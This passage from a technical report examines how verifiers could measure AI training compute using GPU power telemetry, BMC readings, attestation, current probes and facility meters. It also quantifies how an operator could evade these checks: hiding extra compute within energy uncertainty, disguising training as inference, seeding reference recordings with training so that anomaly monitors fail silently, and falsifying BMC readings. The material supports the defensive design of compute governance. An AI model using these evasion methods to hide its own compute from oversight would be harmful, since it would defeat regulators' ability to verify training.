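The verifier has to watch for resets. Omnia describes the in-band counter as the energy used since the GPU's driver last reloaded. If the out-of-band counter behaves the same way, a reset erases whatever the GPU has used since the verifier's last reading. With one reading a minute, a reset would erase at most 22 kilojoules of the nearly one billion joules that a GPU drawing 370 watts uses in a month. With one reading a month, an operator could reload the driver on the last day and erase nearly all of the month's energy record. The verifier can detect a reset if the counter has gone down, but can't tell from the counter how much energy is missing.

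An H100's BMC has no documented energy counter for the GPUs, so the verifier would have to add up power readings. Gaps in polling then matter more, because nothing records the energy used during them. One missing day in 30 leaves about 3% of the period unmeasured.

Wassermann and colleagues read the in-band energy counters of 208 H100s once a minute for four weeks and compared the resulting power with measures of activity. Power correlated more strongly with SM activity (0.95) than with GPU utilization (0.79 to 0.86). Energy is therefore a better guide than GPU utilization to how much of the chip is in use. However, it doesn't measure how many operations the chip performs, since an SM can be active while it waits for memory.

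A sensor error of a few percent is small next to the nearly twofold range that comes from data values alone.

### The largest hidden workload an energy total allows

Kimpson and colleagues used this uncertainty to bound how much an operator could cheat. In their scenario, the operator does the work it declares but secretly runs more on the same GPU. The verifier has an accurate power meter and can confirm that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and the GPU's idle state.

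β is the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the power record, divided by the number the machine could perform at peak speed in the declared format over the same period. If β is 0.5, the operator could hide work equal to up to half the machine's peak capacity.

The total energy E has three parts:

E = r_d × D + r_c × H + E₀

D is the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_c are their energy costs per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier sees only E. An honest operator might have used expensive data and had a high overhead, so the verifier can object only if E is greater than

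r_hi × D + E_hi

where r_hi and E_hi are the highest plausible values. A cheater does the opposite, running the declared work at the lowest possible cost, r_lo, with the lowest overhead, E_lo. The difference is energy the cheater can spend without raising an alarm:

H ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × D + (E_hi − E_lo)] / r_c

Dividing by the machine's capacity gives the limit that energy places on hidden work:

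energy limit = s × h + b

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- s is (r_hi − r_lo) / r_c, the uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation divided by the cost of a hidden one.
- b is the range of possible overhead power, divided by the power that hidden operations would draw at the declared format's peak rate.

Time sets a second limit, because the hidden work has to fit into the part of the period that the declared work leaves free:

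time limit = γ × (1 − h)

Here γ is the GPU's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. On an A100, γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers.

For any h, β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the limits are equal, s × h + b = γ × (1 − h), which gives

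h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

The A100 measurements supply the numbers. Declared 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and hidden 8-bit operations cost as little as 0.51. That figure is low partly because it counts only the extra energy used when hidden work fills time in which the GPU would otherwise have idled. So s is 1.09 / 0.51, or about 2.14. Overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a difference of 41.2. At 312 trillion operations per second, hidden operations would draw about 159 watts, so b is 41.2 / 159, or about 0.26. Then

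β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that define that capacity. If all 1,024 A100s in the example behaved like the measured one, their operator could declare 3.5 × 10^23 operations and the energy total could not rule out another 9.6 × 10^23.

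An operator could hide less computation if the hidden work were a frontier training run. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for such training and expect it to use 16-bit floating-point numbers instead. 16-bit operations run no faster than the declared work, so γ is 1, and each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules. β* then falls to 0.66, still about two-thirds of a machine.

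### A cheating run that went undetected

The formula assumes a cheater can reach the best value of every variable at once, which may be impossible on a real GPU. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to cheat on an A100 and measured how much compute they could hide.

The experiment compared two ten-second runs. The honest run multiplied 16-bit matrices filled with data that takes a lot of energy to process, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of 16-bit multiplications on data that takes less energy and used the energy it saved for 8-bit work. The cheating run counted as undetected if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

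The largest hidden workload that passed used 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The declared work used only 0.216, so the GPU performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. At that level of declared work, the formula allows a hidden workload of up to 0.72. For a verifier who checks the format but has only a power meter, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The experiment proves that a power meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that an operator could hide 0.41 of a machine's worth of useful computing. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. Operations on real model data would have used more energy, so fewer of them could have been hidden.

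### Assumptions that tighten the limit

A verifier who knows more, or is willing to assume more, can reduce β*. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | β* |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language model | 0.071 |
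| The GPU's overhead is that of a GPU with a program loaded | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own GPUs removes most of the uncertainty about the work's data. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier's result would then be within about 0.05 picojoules per operation of the operator's true energy use. They based this on other A100s of the same model, which differed by 2–3%. If the two sides used chips from different manufacturers and the gap were 0.2 picojoules per operation, β* would be about 0.54.

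This step also requires the verifier to know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator could run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did and use the energy saved for hidden work. In that case β* would stay near 1, and repeating the work would achieve almost nothing.

The third row brings the largest reduction. The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. To measure the energy that useful work requires, the researchers ran one layer of an 8-bit version of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, on real text. The more efficient of two configurations used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy could power about a fifth as many hidden operations. The researchers tested only two configurations of one layer, and a cheater might find useful work that takes less energy per operation.

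The last condition narrows the range of possible overhead. The lowest overhead reading came from a cold GPU on which no program had started, and a GPU doing declared work can't be in that state. Excluding that reading cuts the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, and a direct, trustworthy measurement of it would lower β* to 0.030.

Because β is a share of capacity, a large operator can hide a lot of work even when β is low. β* is 0.23 when the verifier repeats the declared work and any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. If that figure held for every GPU, an operator with about 18,000 A100s could hide 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in 90 days.

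### Conditions that BMC readings could meet

Clock speed is the most valuable reading a BMC could add, because repeating the declared work is of little use without it. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possible sources, none of which they consider ready for use: telemetry that the chip certifies, a facility policy of fixing the clock speed, and an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions.

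The GB200's BMC publishes clock speed, and Google's configuration file for it also includes a voltage sensor for each GPU. Voltage would indicate energy per operation even more directly than clock speed does, since energy per operation depends on the square of voltage. The same file contains an out-of-band control for the GPU's clock limit, and the BMC can apparently allow or refuse changes from the host to that limit and other listed settings. A cloud provider might therefore be able to fix the clock speed of a rented server and prevent the tenant from changing it.

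Other readings could support the remaining conditions. Memory bandwidth would show whether the declared work fetched its data as often as it did when the verifier repeated it. Memory in use would help confirm that the GPU had a program loaded, which is the condition for reaching 0.059. A counter for integer tensor operations could reveal hidden 8-bit work while the declared work was 16-bit. No reading can establish in advance that hidden work will use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, because that is an assumption about what the operator wants to do.

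All of this requires readings that the operator cannot falsify. A verifier with trustworthy readings of tensor-core activity, clock speed and number formats could estimate the operations directly and would hardly need the energy limit. Energy is most useful for checking the GPU's own counters when the verifier trusts a power meter more than those counters.

Every measurement behind β comes from one model of A100 in one computing cluster, so the values don't apply to an H100 or a GB200. Kimpson and colleagues took the energy figures from the GPU's own in-band counter and could not control the GPU's clock speed, so the 1.16 probably understates how much room to cheat an operator with that control would have. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole facility, where an operator can choose how to spread the declared work over many GPUs and an outside meter would also pick up cooling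 and power conversion. The GB200 has the best out-of-band readings for tightening the limit, but nobody has published the energy measurements needed to calculate β for it.

### From a group of GPUs to one training run

The methods above measure all the computation that a group of GPUs performed, but a compute threshold applies to one model. The group's total can be much higher or lower than the model's.

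The total for the GPUs overstates a model's training compute if the GPUs also ran other work, such as inference or abandoned experiments. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends leaving abandoned experiments out of a model's total. Power smoothing also inflates the figure. Meta's filler calculations run on the tensor cores, so estimates based on either energy or tensor-core activity would include them.

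To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. In one NVIDIA run, the training software left this recalculation out of its count and reported 26% of peak, while the hardware estimate was 34%. When the engineers included it, the software's figure rose to 33%. A rule has to specify whether such operations count before anyone can compare a hardware estimate with a declaration.

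The total for one group of GPUs can also be too low, because a run can move between groups and stop and start many times. The run on 6,144 GB200s comprised at least 174 separate jobs over 711 hours of training, averaging about four hours each. A verifier who treated each job as a separate run would have counted at least 174 small runs instead of one large one. To total the run's compute correctly, the verifier has to know which GPUs worked together at each moment and that each job continued training the model from an earlier job.

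Telemetry can help with the first of these. GPUs in one synchronized job pause and restart together, and traffic over NVLink shows that GPUs in the same server or rack are exchanging data. Google's configuration also has an entry for the layout of NVLink connections across servers, but the layout shows only which GPUs could work together. Links between racks usually run over a separate network, so the verifier would also need records from that network's switches.

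BMC readings cannot show whether two jobs trained the same model, because they contain no information about the model's weights. If a job stops and another of the same size starts an hour later, the second could be training the same model or a new one. The operator's scheduling records would normally settle the question, but the operator could alter them. Shavit's proposal to save snapshots of the weights would provide stronger evidence. If one job continues another, its starting weights should match the earlier job's final weights, and a verifier could check this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints without seeing the weights.

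The verifier also has to find other compute that the law attributes to the model, such as synthetic data generation. GPUs in another building may have generated that data months earlier.

This kind of computing can take far more operations than the training itself. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. They would count both toward the total, so a verifier who added up only the GPU-hours that a classifier labeled as training would miss more than 99% of it.

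Even a perfect record of every GPU would not show how to count the compute behind a combined model. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and builds them into one, the total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model, but acknowledge that developers might exploit this rule.

A verifier can still check whether the declared runs account for the measured total. The European Commission accepts estimates based on a model's design as well as on hardware use, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The usual design-based formula is six operations per weight for every token of training data, so training a 70-billion-weight model on 790 billion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^23 operations. That would match the total for the 1,024 A100s running at 40% of peak for 30 days.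 If the operator had declared only 480 billion tokens, or 2.0 × 10^23 operations, the verifier could ask what the other 1.3 × 10^23 were for. They might have been used for repeated calculations, experiments, inference or an undeclared run.

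## Whether the readings can be trusted, and what an outside sensor adds

Classifiers and compute estimates are only reliable if the verifier receives the values the sensors measured. That is usually a safe assumption when a cloud provider monitors a tenant, but not when a verifier monitors the hardware's owner.

### Who controls each link

| Link | Provider watches a tenant | Verifier watches an owner |
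|---|---|---|
| Power sensor on the GPU's board | Provider | Owner |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA writes and signs it, provider installs it | NVIDIA writes and signs it, owner installs it |
| Management bus and accelerator controller | Provider | Owner |
| BMC and its firmware | Provider | Owner |
| Management network | Provider | Owner |
| Software that analyzes the readings | Provider | Verifier, if it runs on the verifier's computers |

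A tenant cannot ordinarily change out-of-band readings. The main exception is by exploiting a security flaw. NVIDIA has found vulnerabilities in BMCs, so a provider has to keep BMC firmware up to date.

A regulator doesn't automatically share the provider's advantage. If the provider collects and forwards the readings, the regulator has to trust the provider, much as a verifier has to trust an owner.

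An owner could send false readings, or replay genuine ones from an earlier period of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that a better classifier cannot solve this problem, because it would still receive no data about the hidden work. They were discussing in-band telemetry, but a BMC has the same weakness when its owner controls the firmware and the network.

The GPU's firmware is probably the hardest link for an owner to change, because NVIDIA signs it. But according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

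### What attestation proves

Servers already have a cryptographic way to check that a component is genuine, called attestation. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines the common method, which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each device a private key and usually a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Another computer, often the BMC, sends the device a random challenge.
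3. The device signs the challenge, and the computer checks the signature against the certificate.
4. The device reports "measurements" of its firmware and settings, and can sign those too.

In SPDM, a measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It is not a power or temperature reading.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar procedure in NVIDIA's GPUs. Each GPU has an identity key fused into the chip. It also combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which signs the attestation report. The software checking the report then compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

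A successful check shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but it does not verify a particular reading, such as a draw of 400 watts at noon. In the OCP draft by Blocker and colleagues, the BMC uses SPDM to check the device's identity and firmware, and then separately reads its sensors through PLDM.

According to the manual for the BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField network processors, a request for signed firmware measurements can include a fresh 32-byte random number, which prevents anyone from answering with an old reply. The power reading in the OpenBMC test had weaker protection because nothing tied it to a particular request or moment.

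SPDM can also open a secure session, which encrypts or authenticates whatever the two devices send each other afterward. If that included sensor readings, nobody could alter them unnoticed between the GPU and the BMC. However, the OCP draft does not require the SPDM commands that open a session, so a card can comply without supporting sessions. Even with a session, the protection would end at the BMC, which belongs to the owner.

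Attestation can cover the BMC as well. According to NVIDIA, a separate security component on a GB200 switch system signs a measurement of the BMC's firmware image. A verifier could use such a check to confirm that a BMC runs a version known to pass readings on unchanged. Someone would first have to examine and approve that version, and the verifier would still need proof that the readings came from that BMC.

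### What trustworthy telemetry would require

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their classifier would need before anyone could use it on an untrusted owner:

- a tamper-resistant read path, so that the monitoring program gets the value that the hardware recorded;
- signed telemetry, using a key rooted in the hardware and a fresh random number, so that nobody can substitute or replay readings on their way to the verifier;
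- verified monitoring software, so that the owner can't swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

This list is for NVML readings. BMC readings need protection along the whole path through the GPU's firmware, the management bus, any accelerator controller and the BMC. Signing each reading inside the GPU would be the simplest solution, since the components after the GPU would only have to pass the signed message along. If the BMC signed the readings instead, the verifier would also have to trust every link between the BMC and the GPU.

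Out-of-band monitoring could make the software requirement easier to meet. One reading a second produces little enough data to send off site, so the verifier could run the classifier on its own computer. An owner who refused to hand over raw readings would have to accept verified software on its premises.

Even a signed reading can be wrong. The signature proves which chip sent the number, but not that the sensor was accurate or that nobody had tampered with the circuit around it. Checking the sensor and circuit would take calibration and physical inspection.

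### How much of this exists in 2026

No GPU on the market appears to offer all three protections. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Monfared and colleagues add that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

Ansari rates how close various governance mechanisms are to use. The ones that bear on telemetry are:

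| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Facility power monitoring | Ready for coarse detection |
| Workload classification | Ready with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Physical inspection | Ready |
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists determined attackers | Needs research and development |
| Operation counters built for governance | Need research and development |

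Of these, a trustworthy counter would solve the most problems, because it would measure compute directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use.

The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters already in GPUs. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because manufacturers designed those counters for debugging, and would use it only for domestic rules and cooperative providers. For international agreements, Ansari prefers a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose. Ansari also argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible.

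A GPU's owner has unlimited physical access to it, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on secret keys. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts and attests work on a GPU, is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that broke it at low cost.

The nearest commercial product is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It combines GPU telemetry with a cryptographic check of the GPU's integrity, which so far works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*.

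The service would not satisfy a suspicious verifier. Its software runs on the GPU servers, so the telemetry is in-band, and NVIDIA describes it as opt-in and installed by customers. Confirming that a GPU is genuine also doesn't show that the host's software reports its readings accurately.

### A current probe on one GPU

A verifier can bring its own sensor instead of relying on the owner's equipment. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported testing this on a single H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the GPU's power cable.

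They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other programs or an idle GPU. The AI recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A two-stage random forest, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, used 30 features that mostly describe how the current's fluctuations are spread across frequencies. On models it had not seen, the classifier labeled 97% of recordings correctly. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

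The classifier needed far fewer than ten million samples a second. Its accuracy was still 95% at 38,000, though that is tens of thousands of times the sampling rate of a typical BMC.

Training and inference recordings of the same model differed only in the task, which makes the comparison fair. But the inference recordings contained only forward passes over whole blocks of text, as in prefill, and no decode, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would work on a normal chat service.

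The researchers then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They measured how much training slowed on four of the models. The detection ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Disguise | Training speed lost | Detected by a classifier fitted to ordinary work | Detected after also fitting to the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update split up, with inference between the pieces | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
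| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training steps mixed with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA steps mixed with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest to detect because the optimizer update filled only about 50 milliseconds, or 1%, of each five-second recording. The classifier's features describe the whole recording, so such a short event barely changes them.

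Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It calculates

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

where both quantities describe how strongly the current fluctuates. In the disguised LoRA recordings, the depth was typically about 0.68, which means that the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the depth passes a threshold and most of the signal during the dip lies below 10,000 Hz. The frequency condition excludes idle moments, which consist mainly of high-frequency noise. With this rule, detection rose to 98–100%.

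The rule's record on false alarms is less certain. The researchers set the threshold just high enough that no ordinary inference or non-AI recording triggered it, so a perfect score on those recordings was guaranteed. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule produced some false alarms. They also did not test the rule against someone who knew about it and designed training to avoid it.

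Scaling the measurement from one GPU to a data center would take a lot of equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a verifier would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Their H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but the GPUs in a typical eight-GPU server draw power through a shared baseboard, so the probe would have to attach somewhere else.

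### Checking a GPU against its declared work

A classifier like this one has to learn to recognize training, even when it is disguised in ways nobody has invented yet. In November 2026, Kimpson instead tried having the operator declare what a GPU will run. The verifier records that work, and a program flags anything that differs from the recordings.

The experiment used the same kind of GPU and probe, with 23.4 hours of recordings at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all with one small language model of 168 million parameters. The hidden work included training that alternated with inference, training that ran alongside inference as a separate program, and training with irregular timing or a lower power limit.

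The program is an isolation forest. It splits the recordings of declared work at random values of random features until each five-second window is separated from the rest. A window unlike the others separates after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings. A new window begins every second, and an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

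The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows in every group of disguised training, although it had learned from no examples of training. Kimpson also hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the median is calculated from the other 141. All of these episodes alternated training with inference rather than running both at the same time.

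The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. The alarm came while the GPU was idle, and at that rate 1,000 idle GPUs would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. There were no false alarms during inference, but that period was so short that the true rate for one GPU could still be as high as about six an hour.

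An alarm means only that the GPU ran something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, and it also flagged a training program that discarded its updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

This approach suits a data center that runs a few predictable programs. A cloud company with thousands of customers could hardly declare and record every program in advance. Kimpson did not test how the method performs as the list of declared programs grows.

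The same paper also took classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on the new ones. The version fitted to disguised training detected every run in which training and inference ran side by side, but it also labeled all of the declared prefill as training. The version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill but completely missed the hardest of those runs. The recording equipment differed somewhat, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that fitting a classifier to disguises can make it flag genuine inference, even on the same model of GPU.

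### How a bad reference recording defeats the check

The method depends on its reference recordings of declared work. One part of them trains the program to recognize such work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. A mistake in either part can ruin the check, and the verifier may not notice.

Kimpson first left declared work out of the reference. The table shows how well each version detected training that ran beside inference.

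| Used to teach the program | Used to set the threshold | Hidden training detected | Behavior during declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | No alarms |

With only decode in both parts, the program flags idle GPUs and raises an alarm almost constantly. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

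The failure in the last row is more dangerous. The program has not learned to recognize idling, so it gives idle windows high scores. The recordings used to set the threshold include those windows, which raises it from 0.63 to 0.79. Hidden training scores below 0.79, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

An operator could cause the same kind of silent failure by running training while the verifier makes the reference. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recordings exceed. If training makes up 5% of those recordings and scores higher than everything else, the threshold falls among the training scores. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work, about 90 seconds in half an hour, was enough to hide the hardest run completely.

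The monitor also becomes less reliable when the recordings used to fit it include training workloads, because it can then classify them as normal. When training workloads made up 7% of the windows in those recordings, the monitor stopped flagging full fine-tuning but still detected LoRA.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor in the table flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this test would have exposed it. But the monitor with 18 added windows still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the better-hidden run, so the test has to include training that looks as much like declared work as possible.

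Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days. A short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same decode work on other days. Supervision means that someone on site has enough control over the GPU to know what it is running, at least during the recording.

### Timing tests for untrusted machines

Monfared and colleagues asked what a verifier could learn without trusted telemetry or a sensor of its own. Their method gives the GPU a task and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else.

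They consider four situations: the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU, trusts only a protected area on the host, trusts NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, or trusts the host but not the GPU. Their tests are meant to be useful even in the first of these. Each test puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

- searching for a number that satisfies a cryptographic condition, which uses memory and many processing units at once;
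- a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result;
- large matrix multiplications on the tensor cores;
- calculations on a large block of random data that has to stay in the GPU's memory.

On an older T4 GPU and an H100, answers took longer when a language model was also running, and larger models caused longer delays. The search test needs many repetitions because finding the number is partly luck. Its solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of the researchers' 300 solutions has an uncertainty of about 6%. A small amount of hidden work could therefore go unnoticed.

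The memory test is faster. The verifier places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the memory of an H100. At unpredictable times, it sends fresh random numbers and asks for a result that depends on those numbers and the stored data. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link, which added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit on the GPU alongside the block, so it caused a clearly visible delay.

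The first three tests run continuously, use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses little power, but it would leave only 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100, so it seems best suited to GPUs that an operator has declared idle.

The tests measure how busy a GPU is or how much memory is free, so none of them distinguishes training from inference. Monfared and colleagues did not set detection thresholds or report error rates. Kimpson and colleagues object that tests of this kind run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. In particular, a different GPU of the same model could answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues accept this possibility, but it would matter to a verifier who wants to know about one specific GPU.

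### Comparing three places to measure

| | BMC telemetry | Probe at the GPU | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually one reading a second | Tens of thousands to millions of samples a second | Varies; at least two readings a second to track a cadence |
| Signals | Power; on newer servers also temperature and energy, and on the GB200 memory use and chip activity | Changes in one GPU's supply current | Total power, including cooling and other equipment |
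| Who controls it | Provider or owner | Verifier, if it can protect the probe | Verifier, if it installs its own meter |
| Access needed | A read-only network account | Physical access to every monitored GPU | Access to the power feed |

BMC telemetry is the cheapest of the three to collect and can include the most kinds of signal, but it is also the only one that an owner can falsify without touching any measuring equipment. An outside sensor provides only one signal, but that signal does not pass through the owner's chips or software. Kimpson and colleagues note that such sensors could be added to existing data centers, which avoids waiting years for new chips.

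The verifier still has to protect an outside sensor. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp say a real one would need its own tamper-resistant mechanisms. The probe also missed any current the H200 drew through its PCIe slot instead of its cable.

Fast sampling also makes a probe a greater privacy risk than BMC readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which a network's weights were recovered from physical signals, and others in which side-channel measurements helped researchers reconstruct users' text. Developers might object to a sensor that could expose their models, even if its stated purpose is only to detect training. Since the classifier worked almost as well at 38,000 samples a second, a verifier could limit the probe to a lower rate, but nobody appears to have measured how much privacy that would protect.

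### Checking BMC totals with an outside meter

A verifier can combine the detail of BMC readings with the independence of an outside meter. All the electricity that the GPUs use has to pass through the building's power feed, so the two records should agree:

metered power = (GPU power + other server power) / efficiency + building power

Here efficiency is the share of incoming power that remains after conversion to the voltages the servers use, and building power covers cooling and lighting. The verifier gets GPU power from the BMCs and measures or estimates the rest.

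Suppose a room has 100 servers with 800 H100s, on a feed that does not supply the cooling. Assume for illustration that the other parts of each server use 2 kilowatts and that the efficiency is 95%. If the GPUs are training at an average of 637 watts each, the meter shows about 747 kilowatts. If the owner's BMCs report only 200 watts per GPU, the expected total is 379 kilowatts, and the 368-kilowatt difference would be easy to notice.

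Smaller falsifications could fall within the calculation's margin of error. If the verifier can predict the total only to within 5%, about 35 kilowatts of GPU power could go unexplained in that room. An H100 already draws about 73 watts when idle, so the unexplained power is enough to train on roughly 63 GPUs reported as idle. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the same share would be nearly 7,900 GPUs. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions, 6,000 H100s can exceed the EU threshold in 90 days.

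The verifier could reduce the error by running a known load and measuring how much power the meter shows. Comparing changes over time would also help, because constant loads cancel out. When the BMCs report a rise of 100 kilowatts, the meter should show a rise of about 105 at the same moment. If an owner replayed old readings, they would fail this test unless the real work happened to follow the same pattern. Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug comparison did something similar on a desktop computer. In a data center with energy storage, the verifier would have to compare longer periods or place the meter after the storage.

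Agreement between the two records confirms only the total power. An owner could still attribute one server's power to another, and the meter can't check readings of memory use, clock speed or chip activity. An owner could also hide computation even when the energy total is accurate, as the values of β showed.

Probes on a random sample of GPUs could catch some of what the total misses. If an owner falsifies the readings of a share f of its GPUs, the chance that n randomly placed probes include at least one of them is

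1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 7.9%, as in the example, at least one of 50 probes would land on a GPU with falsified readings about 98% of the time. If a probe showed training on a GPU that its BMC reported as idle, that would be strong evidence of deception. The calculation assumes that the owner can't predict where the probes will go or stop the hidden work before inspectors attach them, so the verifier would need to move them without warning.
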